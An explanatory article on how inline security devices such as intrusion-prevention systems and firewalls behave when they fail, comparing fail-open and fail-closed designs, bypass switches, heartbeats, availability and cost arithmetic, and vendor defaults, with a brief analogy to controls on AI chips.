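# Fail-open bypass switches and availability pressure on inline security devices, from network appliances to AI chip controls

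## What happens when an inline security device fails

An inline security device sits in the path of traffic and inspects what passes through it. Examples include the firewall at the edge of an office network and the intrusion-prevention system (IPS), which blocks whatever its rules mark as an attack. All such devices eventually stop working because they lose power, their software crashes, or someone takes them offline for an upgrade. The traffic then either stops until the device works again (failing closed) or continues without inspection (failing open).

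Failing open usually takes extra hardware. Manufacturers sell bypass switches that send traffic around a failed security device, and many operators buy them because they would rather lose inspection for an hour than lose the network. A similar choice comes up wherever a check stands between people and something they need, including in industrial plants, cloud services, software that stops working when its licence expires and, lately, AI chips. Some proposed controls on AI chips could halt the chip when the control itself breaks, and the company that the control exists to constrain would pay for the lost hours.

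### Inline and passive inspection

Suppose a single cable links a company's office to its internet provider, and the company wants to catch attacks that arrive over it.

A company could copy its network traffic to a sensor. Many switches have a spanning port that repeats what crosses the switch, and a network tap does much the same job by connecting to the cable. The sensor is passive because it analyses the copy while the original packets travel on to their destination. Alternatively, the company could cut the cable and put the sensor in the gap. Each packet then enters the device at one port, sits in memory while software compares it with the rules, and leaves by the other port if the software finds nothing wrong.

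Organizations accept inline devices because they can block attacks. The standard American reference on these systems is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published in 2007 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST retired a draft revision in 2022 without finishing it, so the 2007 text still stands. According to the *Guide*, a passive sensor typically cannot reliably stop an attack from reaching its target because it receives only a copy of the traffic. Some passive sensors can inject packets to disrupt a suspicious connection, but this generally works less well than inline blocking. The *Guide* therefore recommends placing sensors inline if they will be used to block attacks, and using passive sensors otherwise.

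With passive inspection, a busy switch may drop some of the copied traffic or stop copying for a while, and installing a tap generally requires some downtime. But a passive sensor adds no handling step, so it causes no delay, and InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* describes passive sensors as the more common choice.

Passive sensors and inline devices differ most when they lose power. When a passive sensor loses power, its alerts stop but traffic continues. It always fails open because the traffic never depended on it. When an inline device loses power, the link goes down, because packets cross between its ports only if working software forwards them. No wire joins the ports when the power is off, and a bypass relay essentially supplies one. The inline device is therefore a single point of failure, a component whose loss takes down everything that runs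 through it.

An inline device can also interrupt the business while working correctly, by blocking harmless traffic that matches a rule. According to the *Guide*, a new installation is likely to produce many such false alarms. The *Guide* recommends starting with a few sensors that have blocking switched off, and mentions that some products have a learning mode, which records what the device would have blocked. Operators therefore face pressure to let traffic through even before a device fails.

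### What one more box does to availability

Availability is the fraction of time that something works. A year has 8,760 hours, so a link with 99.99% availability is down for about 0.9 hours a year. An IPS with 99.9% availability installed in that link is itself down for about 8.8 hours a year.

The office has a connection only while the link and the IPS both work, which makes them what reliability engineers call a series structure. As NTNU's *Reliability of series and parallel structures*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sets out, the availability of a series structure is the product of the availabilities of its parts, provided that the parts fail independently:

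A = 0.9999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9989

That leaves about 9.6 hours of downtime a year, roughly eleven times what the bare link had. (Multiplying corrects for the moments when both are down at once. In this case they come to about three seconds a year, so simply adding the two downtimes gives the same answer.)

A small drop in availability can mean a large increase in downtime. In *Series calculations*, from the operating system maker QNX, two modules that each work 99.999% of the time give 99.998% in series, which doubles the yearly downtime. The less reliable component also accounts for most of the downtime. EventHelix's *System Reliability and Availability* combines a component with 99% availability and one with 99.99%, and the pair is down for 3.69 days a year, compared with 3.65 for the worse component alone. A company that puts a less reliable security device into a very reliable link therefore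 gets roughly the availability of the security device.

One remedy is a high-availability pair, in which one device takes over when the other fails. The unavailabilities of parallel parts multiply, so two 99.9% devices would both be down for 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, about 32 seconds, and the office would be back to about 0.9 hours of downtime. That figure depends heavily on the two devices failing independently. Identical devices running the same software and rules against the same traffic can easily crash together, in which case the second adds very little. The company also still has to decide what should happen when both are down.

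The other remedy is to fail open. Traffic then no longer depends on the IPS, so downtime falls to the link's own 0.9 hours a year without the cost of a second device. The IPS is still down for 8.8 hours a year, and during those hours the company's traffic passes without inspection.

### Fail-open, fail-closed and the trouble with "fail-safe"

In networking, fail-open means that when a device fails, the traffic or work continues without the check, and fail-closed means that it stops until someone restores the check. *Fail Closed, Fail Open, Fail Safe and Failover*, published by Keysight, which sells bypass switches, compares failing closed to a broken metal detector at a courthouse, where people queue at a second door while a technician repairs the first. Its example of failing open is an electronic lock that releases when it can no longer check credentials, so that people can escape a burning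 building.

Some writers use the terms the other way round. A closed switch in an electrical circuit conducts and an open one doesn't, so people who think of the link as a circuit say that a device "fails closed" when its ports stay joined and traffic flows. Technology Evangelist's *Trick or Treating and Why Failing Open is Failing Safe* (2012) uses this sense to criticize vendors of intrusion-prevention hardware. It objects that their products fail closed, letting traffic through unchecked, and argues that security hardware should always fail open, blocking traffic. But its technical notes switch senses and describe the same network cards as ones "that fail open". Readers of product sheets and forum posts therefore have to check which sense each writer means.

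"Fail-safe" has two opposing meanings. Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference for people who write internet standards, defines it first as a synonym for "fail-secure", meaning that the system stays secure when it fails, though the failure may do damage. Under the second definition, the system prevents damage to property and life, though the failure may compromise security. Shirey calls these "opposing design alternatives" and asks authors not to use the word without defining it. NIST's online glossary has since separated the terms, using *fail safe* for preventing damage and *fail secure* for preserving security.

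The term "fail safe" is used inconsistently. Keysight applies it to a device that protects the rest of the network from its own failure, in practice by letting traffic past. Slade (2006) notes in *Dictionary of Information Security* that security people sometimes use it to mean a tendency to fail open. The 2012 post uses it to mean blocking traffic. The disagreement is about more than vocabulary, because what counts as safe depends on what you want to protect.

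### The case for denial by default

The classic argument for failing closed is older than any of these products. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored information in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is "fail-safe defaults", where "safe" means blocking access. The rule is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so the system denies access unless specified conditions for granting it are met. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

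They reason that if a programmer gets a rule wrong in a system that grants access only by explicit permission, somebody who ought to get in will probably be locked out. That person complains, and the programmer finds the error. In a system that grants access unless a rule forbids it, a similar mistake lets in somebody who ought to stay out. Nobody complains, and the error can remain indefinitely because ordinary use never reveals it.

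The same applies to a failed security device. If the link fails closed, users call to complain within minutes, but if it fails open, the network keeps working and the only signal may be an alarm, if the operator has set one up. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, also weighs against failing open. It requires the system to check every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when operators tend to switch a bypass on.

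It is less clear how far the principle applies to an IPS. An IPS works by exclusion, passing any traffic its rules don't match, so failing open treats all traffic the way the IPS already treats unrecognised traffic. A firewall that admits only listed kinds of traffic works by permission, and failing open reverses its default from blocking to allowing. That may be part of why people tolerate fail-open more readily in an IPS than in such a firewall, although Keysight says that fail-open firewalls were more common in the early days, when some organisations thought of a firewall as nice to have.

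Saltzer and Schroeder also treated availability as part of security. Their list of security violations includes unauthorised denial of use, with crashing a system as an example, and they offer their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and insiders may use only in an emergency. The door has a different default in each direction. Most network links carry good and bad traffic in the same direction through the same port, so they cannot separate the two this way.

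### Comparing the two costs

An operator choosing between failing open and failing closed is comparing two hourly rates. The downtime cost, D, is the loss per hour while traffic is stopped. The exposure cost, H, is the expected harm per hour while traffic goes unchecked. H counts only the attacks that the device would have blocked and that nothing else would have. Attacks that the IPS would miss even when working do the same harm whether it is running or not.

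Suppose the device fails f times a year, for t hours each time. Then

yearly cost of failing closed = f × t × D

yearly cost of failing open = f × t × H

Both sides contain f × t, so it cancels, and failing open is cheaper whenever H is below D. The frequency and length of failures affect the size of the cost difference, f × t × (D − H), but not which setting is cheaper.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an outage costs the company $100,000 an hour (D). Suppose also that an attack only the IPS would have stopped arrives once every 1,000 hours and costs $5 million. The expected loss from these attacks without the IPS (H) is then $5 million divided by 1,000, or $5,000 an hour, which is one twentieth of D.

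| Availability of the device | Hours failed per year | Yearly cost, fail-closed | Yearly cost, fail-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 | $8,760,000 | $438,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 | $876,000 | $43,800 |
| 99.99% | 0.876 | $87,600 | $4,380 |

In every row, failing closed costs twenty times as much as failing open. The result would reverse only if the company faced such an attack every 50 hours instead of every 1,000, or stood to lose more than 100 million dollars from each one. A better device or a high-availability pair saves money under either setting but doesn't change which one costs less.

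As with any such estimate, I would trust the direction of this result more than its precision, and it can make fail-open look better than it is in two ways. First, expected cost treats a nearly certain bill of 876,000 dollars as worse than a 0.9% yearly chance of losing 5 million. That's fair enough for a large company, but a small one that couldn't survive the 5 million loss might reasonably pay to avoid it. Second, t cancels only if a failure lasts equally long under both settings, and Saltzer and Schroeder's point about unnoticed mistakes suggests that it often won't. If the staff would repair a dead link in four hours but take two weeks to discover that the IPS has been out of the path, the exposure lasts 84 times as long as the outage would have. In the example above, failing closed becomes the cheaper setting once the exposure lasts more than twenty times as long, so fail-open is much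 worse without a working alarm than with one.

The sum also rests on two larger assumptions, and both of them can break outright.

This calculation assumes that failures are accidental. The average of one attack per 1,000 hours applies to the unchecked hours only if attacks and failures are independent. An attacker who can make the device fail on purpose, called an induced failure, will attack during those hours. If every one-hour failure brought its own 5-million-dollar attack, H would be 5 million dollars an hour, fifty times D. Failing open also gives the attacker a reason to cause failures, so f depends on whether the device fails open or closed and no longer cancels. Failing closed lets anyone who can crash the device cut off the network whenever they like, but an attacker who wants to get in gains nothing by crashing it.

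It also assumes that one party bears both costs. In his 2001 economic analysis *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Anderson argues that trouble is likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one who suffers when protection fails. His evidence is cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a customer disputing a withdrawal was wrong or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security.

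The same split can change which bypass setting a company chooses. Suppose a smaller company, again with invented figures, loses 3,000 dollars for each hour offline and has the same H of 5,000. Failing closed is cheaper overall. But if four fifths of the harm from a successful attack would fall on the company's customers, its own share of H is 1,000 dollars an hour, so it will set the device to fail open even if its calculations are correct. A regulator responsible for the harm but not the downtime could just as easily make the opposite error and insist on fail-closed where it costs far more than it saves. With a control on an AI chip, the owner pays for every idle hour, while most of the harm the control is meant to prevent would fall on other people, and the owner may also have a motive to make the control fail.

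## Bypass switches: what happens when the device loses power

The part that keeps the link working when an IPS loses power has to work without electricity. Most bypass hardware uses a relay, a mechanical switch that an electric current holds in one position and that springs back to the other when the current stops. Manufacturers build relays into some security devices and also sell them in separate boxes called bypass switches.

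### From inspection to plain cable

In the office with a single cable to its internet provider and an inline IPS, a bypass switch goes between the cable and the IPS. Niagara Networks' *Inline Always-on Security*, a product page from a vendor of these switches, describes two network ports and two appliance ports for each protected link. The provider's cable plugs into one network port and the office's cable into the other. Two short cables connect the appliance ports to the two sides of the IPS.

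While the IPS works, a packet from the internet enters the first network port, goes out through an appliance port to the IPS, returns through the other appliance port, and leaves through the second network port for the office. If the power fails, the relay springs back and joins the two network ports, so packets go straight from the provider to the office without passing through the IPS. Citrix's *Ethernet Bypass* describes a relay that does the same job inside a network appliance, which then behaves like a crossover cable, a cable that connects two machines directly.

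Fibre links carry light, which metal contacts can't conduct, so bypass hardware for fibre uses an optical switch. Cisco's *Hardware Bypass Network Modules*, part of the manual for its Firepower 4100 firewalls, describes an optical switch that connects two ports when needed. Cisco calls this a "layer 1" bypass. Layer 1 is the physical layer of a network, the cables and signals, and everything that reads addresses or contents sits above it. A layer 1 bypass therefore has no software that could crash, but it passes all traffic because it can't sort it.

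When the power comes back, the IPS may need several minutes to start, and a relay that moved back at once would cut the link for all of that time. Citrix keeps the relay closed until the appliance has fully started. ("Closed" has its electrical sense here, so the closed relay is what makes the appliance fail open.)

### Heartbeats

A relay that responds only to a loss of power won't bypass an IPS that has frozen with its power on. The link lights may stay lit while no packets get through. Bypass switches therefore send heartbeats, small test packets that leave by one appliance port and should return by the other. In an older manual for its iBypass HD switch, Net Optics gives the example of one heartbeat a second. After three consecutive misses, the switch takes the IPS out of the path. It keeps sending heartbeats and puts the IPS back as soon as one returns.

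The switch's reaction time depends on its settings. Gigamon's *About Heartbeats* lists defaults of one heartbeat every 1,000 milliseconds, a timeout of 500 milliseconds and three retries. If the IPS freezes just after returning a heartbeat, the switch sends the next one a second later and counts it as missing half a second after that. If the retries also go out one second apart and all three fail, the switch acts about four and a half seconds after the freeze. Garland Technology's *EdgeSafe Bypass TAP* lists a default of ten lost heartbeats, which would take about ten seconds at one heartbeat a second.

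At Gigamon's fastest setting, the switch sends a heartbeat every 30 milliseconds, waits 20 milliseconds for it to return and allows no retries, so it reacts within about 50 milliseconds. But one late heartbeat is then enough to remove a healthy IPS from the path, and with Gigamon's default recovery period of 30 seconds, traffic could go uninspected for half a minute. Operators have to balance shorter outages when a device fails against more needless gaps in inspection.

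The heartbeat also has to be a packet that the IPS lets through. Gigamon normally uses an ARP packet, a message that computers on a local network use to find each other's hardware addresses. A device that passes only IPv6 traffic might drop it, and the operator would have to supply a different test packet. An IPS that has stopped blocking anything will still return every heartbeat. To detect this, Gigamon uses a negative heartbeat, a packet that a working device should block. If it comes back, the switch treats the device as failed.

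### One failure, timed

During switchover, the relay has to switch, and the neighbouring devices on each side have to detect that their link has changed and start using it again. Stormshield's *Configuring bypass in Safety mode*, from the current manual for a family of firewalls with built-in bypass, gives a time for each step. The first step relies on a watchdog, a timer that the firewall must keep resetting. If the firewall hangs, the timer runs out and triggers the bypass.

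| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog runs down | 60 s | 240 s |
| Relay switches | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Neighbouring devices detect the change | 3 s | 10 s |
| Total after a software hang | 63.1 s | 250.1 s |
| Total after a power cut (no watchdog) | 3.1 s | 10.1 s |

If the office's link can carry one gigabit per second and is half full, 62.5 megabytes cross it each second. A hung firewall that forwards nothing would then stop between 3.9 and 15.6 gigabytes of traffic, while a power cut would stop only about 0.2 to 0.6 gigabytes. Most of this traffic isn't lost permanently, because TCP, the protocol that carries web pages, email and file transfers, resends whatever doesn't arrive. Users would experience a three-second gap as a slow page. After four minutes, many connections would have timed out, and a phone call would have ended long before that.

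Returning to inspection causes a second, shorter interruption, because the relay moves again and the neighbouring devices have to detect the change. Stormshield resets the bypass automatically when the firewall finishes starting, or the operator can reset it by hand. Connections opened during the bypass then break, and the computers at either end have to reopen them.

The earlier estimate of 0.9 hours of downtime a year for an office that fails open did not include these interruptions. If the IPS's 8.8 hours of failure came as nine hangs of about an hour each, Stormshield's longest timings would add about 39 minutes, and its shortest about ten. Bypass still removes more than nine tenths of the downtime the IPS would cause by failing closed. Most of the rest comes from the watchdog timeout, which the operator can set.

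Other manufacturers give longer times for the neighbours to recover. McAfee says the link takes from a couple of seconds to more than a minute to renegotiate, depending on the equipment, and breaks again when the device returns to inspection. Check Point's installation instructions for a bypass card (2012, revised 2025) give a delay of 15 to 40 seconds when inspection resumes. The delay comes from the Spanning Tree Protocol, which network switches run to avoid loops. When a link comes up, a switch listens for signs of a loop before sending traffic across it. An administrator can turn the protocol off on those ports, though Check Point warns that doing so may severely affect the network.

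A separate bypass switch with its own power supply can avoid most of these delays. The neighbours' cables end at the bypass switch, which is still running when the IPS fails, so their links stay up. The relay moves only if the bypass switch itself loses power.

### Built-in and external bypass

McAfee's IntruShield M-8000, an older IPS for fast links, has no built-in bypass on the ports that carry traffic. McAfee's guide says that these ports fail closed, so a hardware fault in an inline unit brings the network down. To fail open, a customer must buy a separate kit with an external bypass switch. The IPS powers the switch through a control cable, so when the IPS loses power, the switch does too and goes into bypass. This simple design needs no heartbeat to detect a power cut, but every IPS outage breaks the links to neighbouring devices, which then have to renegotiate.

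Cisco puts the bypass inside the firewall, on optional network modules that slot into the chassis. Each module can join only fixed pairs of ports, because its switches physically connect the two ports in each pair. Cisco's *Requirements and prerequisites for inline sets*, which covers the Firepower and Secure Firewall ranges, lists the permitted pairs as ports 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The software rejects any other pairing. In a log Cisco published from a lab device in 2025, an attempt to pair port 5 with the wrong port produced an error message naming port 6 as the correct one.

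The cabling around the device matters too, because during a bypass the neighbours on each side are connected directly to each other. A working firewall can take in traffic at one speed and send it out at another, but a relay can't. For its older IPS 4260, Cisco requires both ports to be on the same interface card, in the same hardware pair, enabled, and set to identical speed and duplex (whether data can flow in both directions at once). The neighbouring switches also have to reverse their transmit and receive wires automatically, since otherwise both could send on the same wires. Cisco says this works only if the ports negotiate their settings automatically. Check Point suggests setting speed and duplex by hand to shorten the delay on return from bypass, but doing this on the Cisco device would disable its bypass.

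If the IPS 4260's ports don't meet the conditions, the software deactivates the bypass and displays a warning. Inspection continues, so an operator who misses the warning may not find out that the device fails closed until it loses power. Cisco recommends testing the bypass by switching the device off and checking that traffic still flows.

### What a built-in bypass leaves uncovered

Even with the right ports and cables, a relay inside a device can't keep the link up when a technician removes the device, because the cables have to be unplugged. Telnet Networks' *Deploying Inline Intrusion Prevention Systems IPS with Bypass Switches* adds that a fault in the IPS may also disable its internal bypass. Telnet Networks sells external switches and offers no failure figures, but the risk is plausible because the relay is in the same box as the parts that fail.

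Not every fault triggers the hardware bypass. Cisco's *Hardware Bypass Triggers* lists crashes, reboots, power loss and a manual command. During a planned software upgrade, the bypass engages only at the end, when the firewall application reboots. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* explains that some software failures that stop inspection don't trigger the hardware bypass, because a separate software setting governs them.

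Connections that the firewall has altered are a harder problem. TCP numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can put it in order and detect gaps. Many firewalls rewrite these numbers to make them harder for attackers to guess. Cisco's *Configure automatic hardware bypass for power failure (ISA 3000)* explains that when such a firewall drops out of the path, the rewriting stops, and the receiving computer drops the connection because it gets numbers it doesn't expect. Cisco recommends turning the rewriting off on firewalls that use the bypass. Even then, some connections break because the link goes down briefly during the switch.

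Check Point goes further and requires customers to disable several features before they use its bypass card. These include HTTPS inspection (which decrypts web traffic to inspect it), protection against one common kind of flooding attack, and settings that hold a file back until the antivirus check finishes. Each of these interferes with the connection in a way that a sudden bypass would expose. According to Check Point, the computers at each end could then keep sending each other corrections indefinitely, which it calls an "ACK storm".

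An operator who disables these features loses their protection all year, including the hours when the device works. That loss can outweigh the savings from failing open in the earlier comparison of downtime cost (D) and exposure cost (H). There, with H at $5,000 an hour, a device with 99.9% availability cost $43,800 a year failing open and $876,000 failing closed. If the disabled features account for 1% of the harm that the device prevents, giving them up costs $50 an hour over the roughly 8,750 hours a year that the device works, or about $438,000. That is ten times the cost of the unchecked hours. At about 2%, failing closed with every feature on becomes cheaper. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so the share could easily exceed 2% for a company that relies on HTTPS inspection. A company that never used these features loses nothing by disabling them.

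### The sellers' case and Fortinet's advice

Companies that sell external bypass switches mainly cite uptime and easier maintenance as the benefits. Niagara Networks points out that without a bypass switch, even disconnecting an inline device for maintenance would interrupt traffic. Garland Technology's *Easily Manage Cisco Firepower with Zero Downtime* promises "no maintenance windows". Maintenance windows are scheduled outages, often at night, for work that would disturb users. For this work, Garland's switches have a forced-bypass mode that sends traffic around the security device regardless of the heartbeat results.

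The maintenance argument is strong because security devices need frequent updates, and an administrator who must arrange an outage for each one will probably install fewer of them. An hour of bypass could easily prevent weeks of running with outdated rules. But "zero downtime" refers only to the network. The IPS is still down during the work, and Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation applies during maintenance too. The switch also ignores heartbeats during a forced bypass, so the IPS stays out of the path until someone puts it back, and users will see nothing that would remind anyone to do so.

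Forcing a bypass can be very easy. Check Point's *Fonic Bypass*, which covers two small appliances with the feature built in, describes a button on the side of the case that sends traffic around the inspection when held down for more than five seconds. The button is convenient for a technician in a branch office, but anyone else who can reach the box can use it just as easily.

Fortinet, which makes security appliances, is more cautious about its own bypass. Its *Fail-to-wire for power loss/reboots* covers FortiWeb, a firewall for web applications. When FortiWeb has no power, it cuts the connection unless an administrator has enabled the bypass. Fortinet suggests enabling it if a contract requires uninterrupted connectivity, or if the customer considers an interruption a greater risk than being open to attack, which amounts to D being larger than H. Otherwise, it says a high-availability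 pair is usually better, because bypass degrades security while the appliance is down and a standby device doesn't.

Fortinet has a commercial interest here, since the standby would be a second FortiWeb. McAfee likewise sells sensors and recommends deploying two of them when they run inline. But the US Defense Department, which sells neither product, reached a similar view. STIG Viewer's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS) Security Requirements Guide* (2017) reproduces the department's requirement that a failed IPS either stop forwarding traffic or keep enforcing its security policies. The guide concludes that the department should keep its networks available through redundant devices instead of a policy of failing open. This suits an organisation that would rather lose its connection than run without inspection, whereas an online shop would usually choose to stay connected.

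A few products try to avoid the choice between failing open and failing closed by filtering traffic during the bypass. Asterfusion's *Fail Open vs. Fail Close* (2026) describes a packet broker, a device that distributes traffic among security tools. When all the tools fail, the broker forwards only traffic that matches a preset list of addresses and ports. This works like a basic firewall and is safer than letting all traffic through. But the filter works only while the broker has power and is working, and Asterfusion says customers still need a separate bypass switch in case the broker fails.

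### What a standby device costs and what it misses

A high-availability pair needs a second device with its own licences, more ports on the network switches and matching configurations on both units. It usually also means giving up the built-in bypass. Stormshield, Fortinet and Check Point limit bypass to standalone devices, and Cisco doesn't support inline bypass on high-availability pairs managed through its on-device software. A likely reason is that the standby can take over only if traffic moves to its path, while a failed device in bypass would keep the old path open without inspection.

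For the same reason, some inline devices pass a link failure along. Cisco's *Configure an Inline Set* describes an optional setting that takes down the link on one side of the firewall within four seconds of the link on the other side going down. Neighbouring equipment can then detect the break, which a bypass would hide, and send traffic by another route.

Switching to a standby isn't always quicker than bypass. Fortinet warns that the Spanning Tree Protocol usually takes 30 to 60 seconds to settle after a FortiWeb pair fails over, and recommends disabling the protocol on one of the adjacent switches for customers who want uninterrupted traffic. Stormshield's bypass takes effect within about ten seconds of a power cut.

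The main doubt about pairs is whether the second device takes over. Potharaju and Jain (2013), in *Demystifying the Dark Side of the Middle*, studied failures over two years at a service provider with more than 2,000 firewalls, load balancers (which spread requests across servers), IPS units and similar devices in its data centres. For firewalls and load balancers, failover was ineffective in about 33% of cases. The causes were configuration bugs, faults in the failover itself, and mismatched software versions on the two devices. The earlier figure of 32 seconds of downtime a year for a pair excludes all of these because it covers only independent hardware faults.

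The study covered one provider between 2010 and 2012 and doesn't give a comparable failover figure for IPS units. The office's invented figures still show how much a rate like that would matter. The table assumes that when a takeover fails, the problem lasts as long as the repair would have taken with a single device. It leaves out the price of the second device and assumes that no features have to be disabled for the bypass to work.

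| Arrangement | Yearly cost of failures |
|---|---|
| One IPS, fail-closed | $876,000 |
| One IPS, fail-open | $43,800 |
| Pair, fail-closed if takeover fails | about $289,000 |
| Pair, external bypass if takeover fails | about $14,500 |

With these numbers, a pair that fails closed beats a single IPS with a bypass only if takeover works more than 95% of the time. That helps explain why a company might choose to fail open even if it can afford a second device. The cheapest arrangement is a pair with an external bypass around it. Fortinet suggests this for sites where both units could lose power at once, and Keysight sells bypass switches that support a standby tool in this way. This arrangement saves about $29,000 a year compared with a single IPS that fails open, so the office should pay no more than that each year for the second device.

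Testing would raise the takeover rate, and Potharaju and Jain call for rigorous testing of failover. But according to the Defense Department's guide, an IPS's failure behaviour usually can't be tested on a live network. The guide calls for tests in a laboratory or before installation, or else the vendor's assurance. A test before installation can't catch a mismatch that appears later, when someone updates one unit but not the other.

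Potharaju and Jain counted failures, not bypass settings, so their study doesn't measure what share of operators choose to fail open. Product defaults are weak evidence of that share. On the M-8000, FortiWeb, Stormshield's firewalls and Check Point's bypass card, someone has to buy or enable the bypass. The manufacturers evidently expect some customers to want it.

Potharaju and Jain's study shows that power loss is a small part of the problem. Over four years, firewalls, IPS units and similar devices made up 11% of the provider's network equipment but contributed to 43% of its high-severity incidents, so operators have good reason to worry about their effect on availability. Yet most of the failures were what the study calls "grey", with connections dropping in and out, and it was less common for a device to stop completely.

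A relay works well when a device stops completely. Intermittent faults are harder to handle, because a switch that reacts to each one will move traffic back and forth, and a built-in relay interrupts the link for seconds every time. Asterfusion's remedy is to wait between 1 and 30 seconds before starting a bypass, and to end it only after at least one connection to the security tools has stayed up continuously, typically for 60 seconds or more. Waiting to start the bypass prolongs the outage, and waiting to end it prolongs the gap in inspection. A device that drops one packet in ten could still return enough heartbeats to stay in the path, leaving users with a slow, unreliable connection.

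## Overload and software crashes: when inspection stops but the device stays on

When a packet reaches an IPS, the software that operates the network ports, called the driver, puts it in a buffer, an area of memory where it waits for inspection. The inspection process takes packets from the buffer and returns the ones it allows. If that process crashes, restarts to load new rules or can't keep up, the buffer fills. The power is still on and the ports are still up, so a relay that responds to power loss doesn't move. The remaining software has to drop the packets that no longer fit or pass them unchecked.

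A buffer can fill within seconds. Fortinet's *config ips global*, from the manual for version 7.2.2 of its FortiOS firewall software, lists a 64-megabyte buffer, though the size varies by model. The office's half-full gigabit link carries 62.5 megabytes a second, so a buffer that size would fill in about one second if the inspection process stopped completely, or about ten seconds if the process kept running but could handle only 90% of the traffic.

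### Bypass in software

Cisco's firewalls inspect traffic with an engine called Snort. When Snort is busy or down, the hardware bypass doesn't engage. Instead, a software setting called Snort Fail Open lets the operator choose whether the firewall drops traffic or passes it without inspection. Cisco supports the setting on all inline sets (groups of ports that traffic passes between) except those in tap mode, including sets on ports that have no bypass relay. An operator who buys bypass modules to protect uptime can still lose traffic if the firewall is set to drop it when Snort is busy.

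In an answer to Ankur (2009) on Cisco's support forum, a user called marcabal describes how software bypass worked on an older generation of Cisco sensors. As long as the operating system and the driver still work, the driver can forward packets without passing them to the analysis engine. It does so when the engine crashes or is loading a new configuration or an upgrade, or when the customer turns bypass on manually. According to marcabal, software bypass covers most failures, and the relay is needed mainly when the power fails.

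Software bypass can also hide the failure from other equipment. Some of these sensors were modules inside a firewall, which sent them heartbeats. When the analysis engine crashed, the driver returned the heartbeats along with all other traffic, so the firewall detected no failure. A firewall with a working partner would normally have switched traffic to it when the module failed. Instead, traffic stayed on the firewall whose module had stopped inspecting, while the partner's working engine went unused.

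### Defaults when inspection can't keep up

Palo Alto Networks, another large firewall maker, sets different defaults for different queues. *Device > Setup > Content-ID*, in the company's PAN-OS 12.2 manual, describes a queue of up to 64 segments (the pieces into which TCP divides data) waiting for the engine that inspects their contents for threats. When the queue is full, the firewall by default forwards further segments without that inspection. A matching queue for UDP, a simpler protocol that carries much video and voice traffic, has the same limit and default. But the queue for App-ID, which identifies the application that produced the traffic, has the opposite default, which the company advises customers to keep.

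The manual recommends turning off forwarding for the two content queues "for maximum security", but warns that dropping the excess can slow traffic and break some applications, particularly at high volumes. The company leaves forwarding on by default, which causes fewer complaints.

In *Forward segments exceeding TCP content inspection queue*, a thread on the company's user forum, Remo describes following that advice on a new pair of firewalls. For a month and a half the customer reported no connection problems. Then downloads from one website slowed or stopped, while downloads from other sites worked. The firewall had logged no threats or blocked connections, and Remo switched off various other protections before a detailed trace showed that the queue limit was the cause. He restored the default and asked what risk he was now accepting, but the replies dealt with how to repair the connection.

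Another participant in the thread explained that every session has its own queue, which is why one download can fail while thousands of other connections run normally. A full-size segment carries about 1,460 bytes, so 64 of them hold about 93 kilobytes. A download at 100 megabits a second delivers that much in about 7.5 milliseconds. Part of a file can therefore pass unchecked without a crash if the engine briefly falls behind on one connection, for example while it waits for a missing segment.

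A slow connection to the company's cloud service can also leave traffic unchecked, even if the firewall itself has no fault. Some of the firewall's checks send a query to the service and wait for a reply. For DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses, the default wait is 100 milliseconds, after which the firewall releases the response to the user whether or not the service has replied. For some other checks, the operator sets the maximum wait and chooses whether to allow or block the traffic when time runs out.

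Fortinet changed its firewalls' default from passing uninspected traffic to blocking it. Fortinet's *Configuring fail-open*, from the FortiOS 5.0 manual, explains that if the IPS engine fails for any reason, traffic continues without scanning unless the customer changes the setting. By version 6.2, a firewall running short of memory dropped all new sessions that needed this kind of inspection, and version 7.2.2 blocks traffic when the buffer is full. The US Defense Department's rule for FortiGate firewalls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *V 234148* (2025), requires administrators to turn off fail-open for both the IPS and the antivirus scanner.

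| Product and version | Condition | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, inline sets | Snort busy or down | Configurable: drop or pass unchecked |
| Palo Alto Networks, PAN-OS 12.2 | Content queue full | Pass unchecked |
| Palo Alto Networks, PAN-OS 12.2 | App-ID queue full | Don't skip inspection |
| Fortinet, FortiOS 5.0 | IPS engine fails | Pass unchecked |
| Fortinet, FortiOS 7.2.2 | IPS buffer full | Block |
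| Suricata 6 | Exceptional condition | Ignore the exception |
| Suricata 7, inline | Exceptional condition | Drop the connection |

The fail-open setting doesn't always decide what happens. In *Technical Tip*, Fortinet employee ppatel (2020) explains that on firewalls with the company's nTurbo acceleration, packets take a path that never triggers fail-open. If the engine runs out of buffer, the firewall drops traffic even if the customer has enabled fail-open. Customers can turn the acceleration off, but ppatel advises against it because it puts more load on the main processor. The memory thresholds in the Defense Department's rule have a similar effect. At 88% memory use the firewall follows the operator's setting, but at 95% it drops new sessions regardless. A customer who has chosen fail-open may therefore get fail-closed under the heaviest load, when uptime is most at risk.

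### Suricata's new default

Suricata is an open-source inspection engine that several firewall projects build into their products. In version 7, its developers changed the default from permissive to strict, and much of the reaction is public.

Suricata's *12.3. Exception Policies* lists the conditions that count as exceptions. Suricata may reach a memory limit for tracking connections, reordering stream data, or reassembling fragmented packets. A protocol parser may meet data it can't interpret. Suricata may also see a connection "midstream", after missing the opening exchange. In the version 6 manual, *11.3. Exception Policies* gives the default as "ignore", with a notice that it would change in 7.0. By default, Suricata 7 drops the packet and every later packet in the same connection when it runs inline, but still ignores exceptions when it runs passively.

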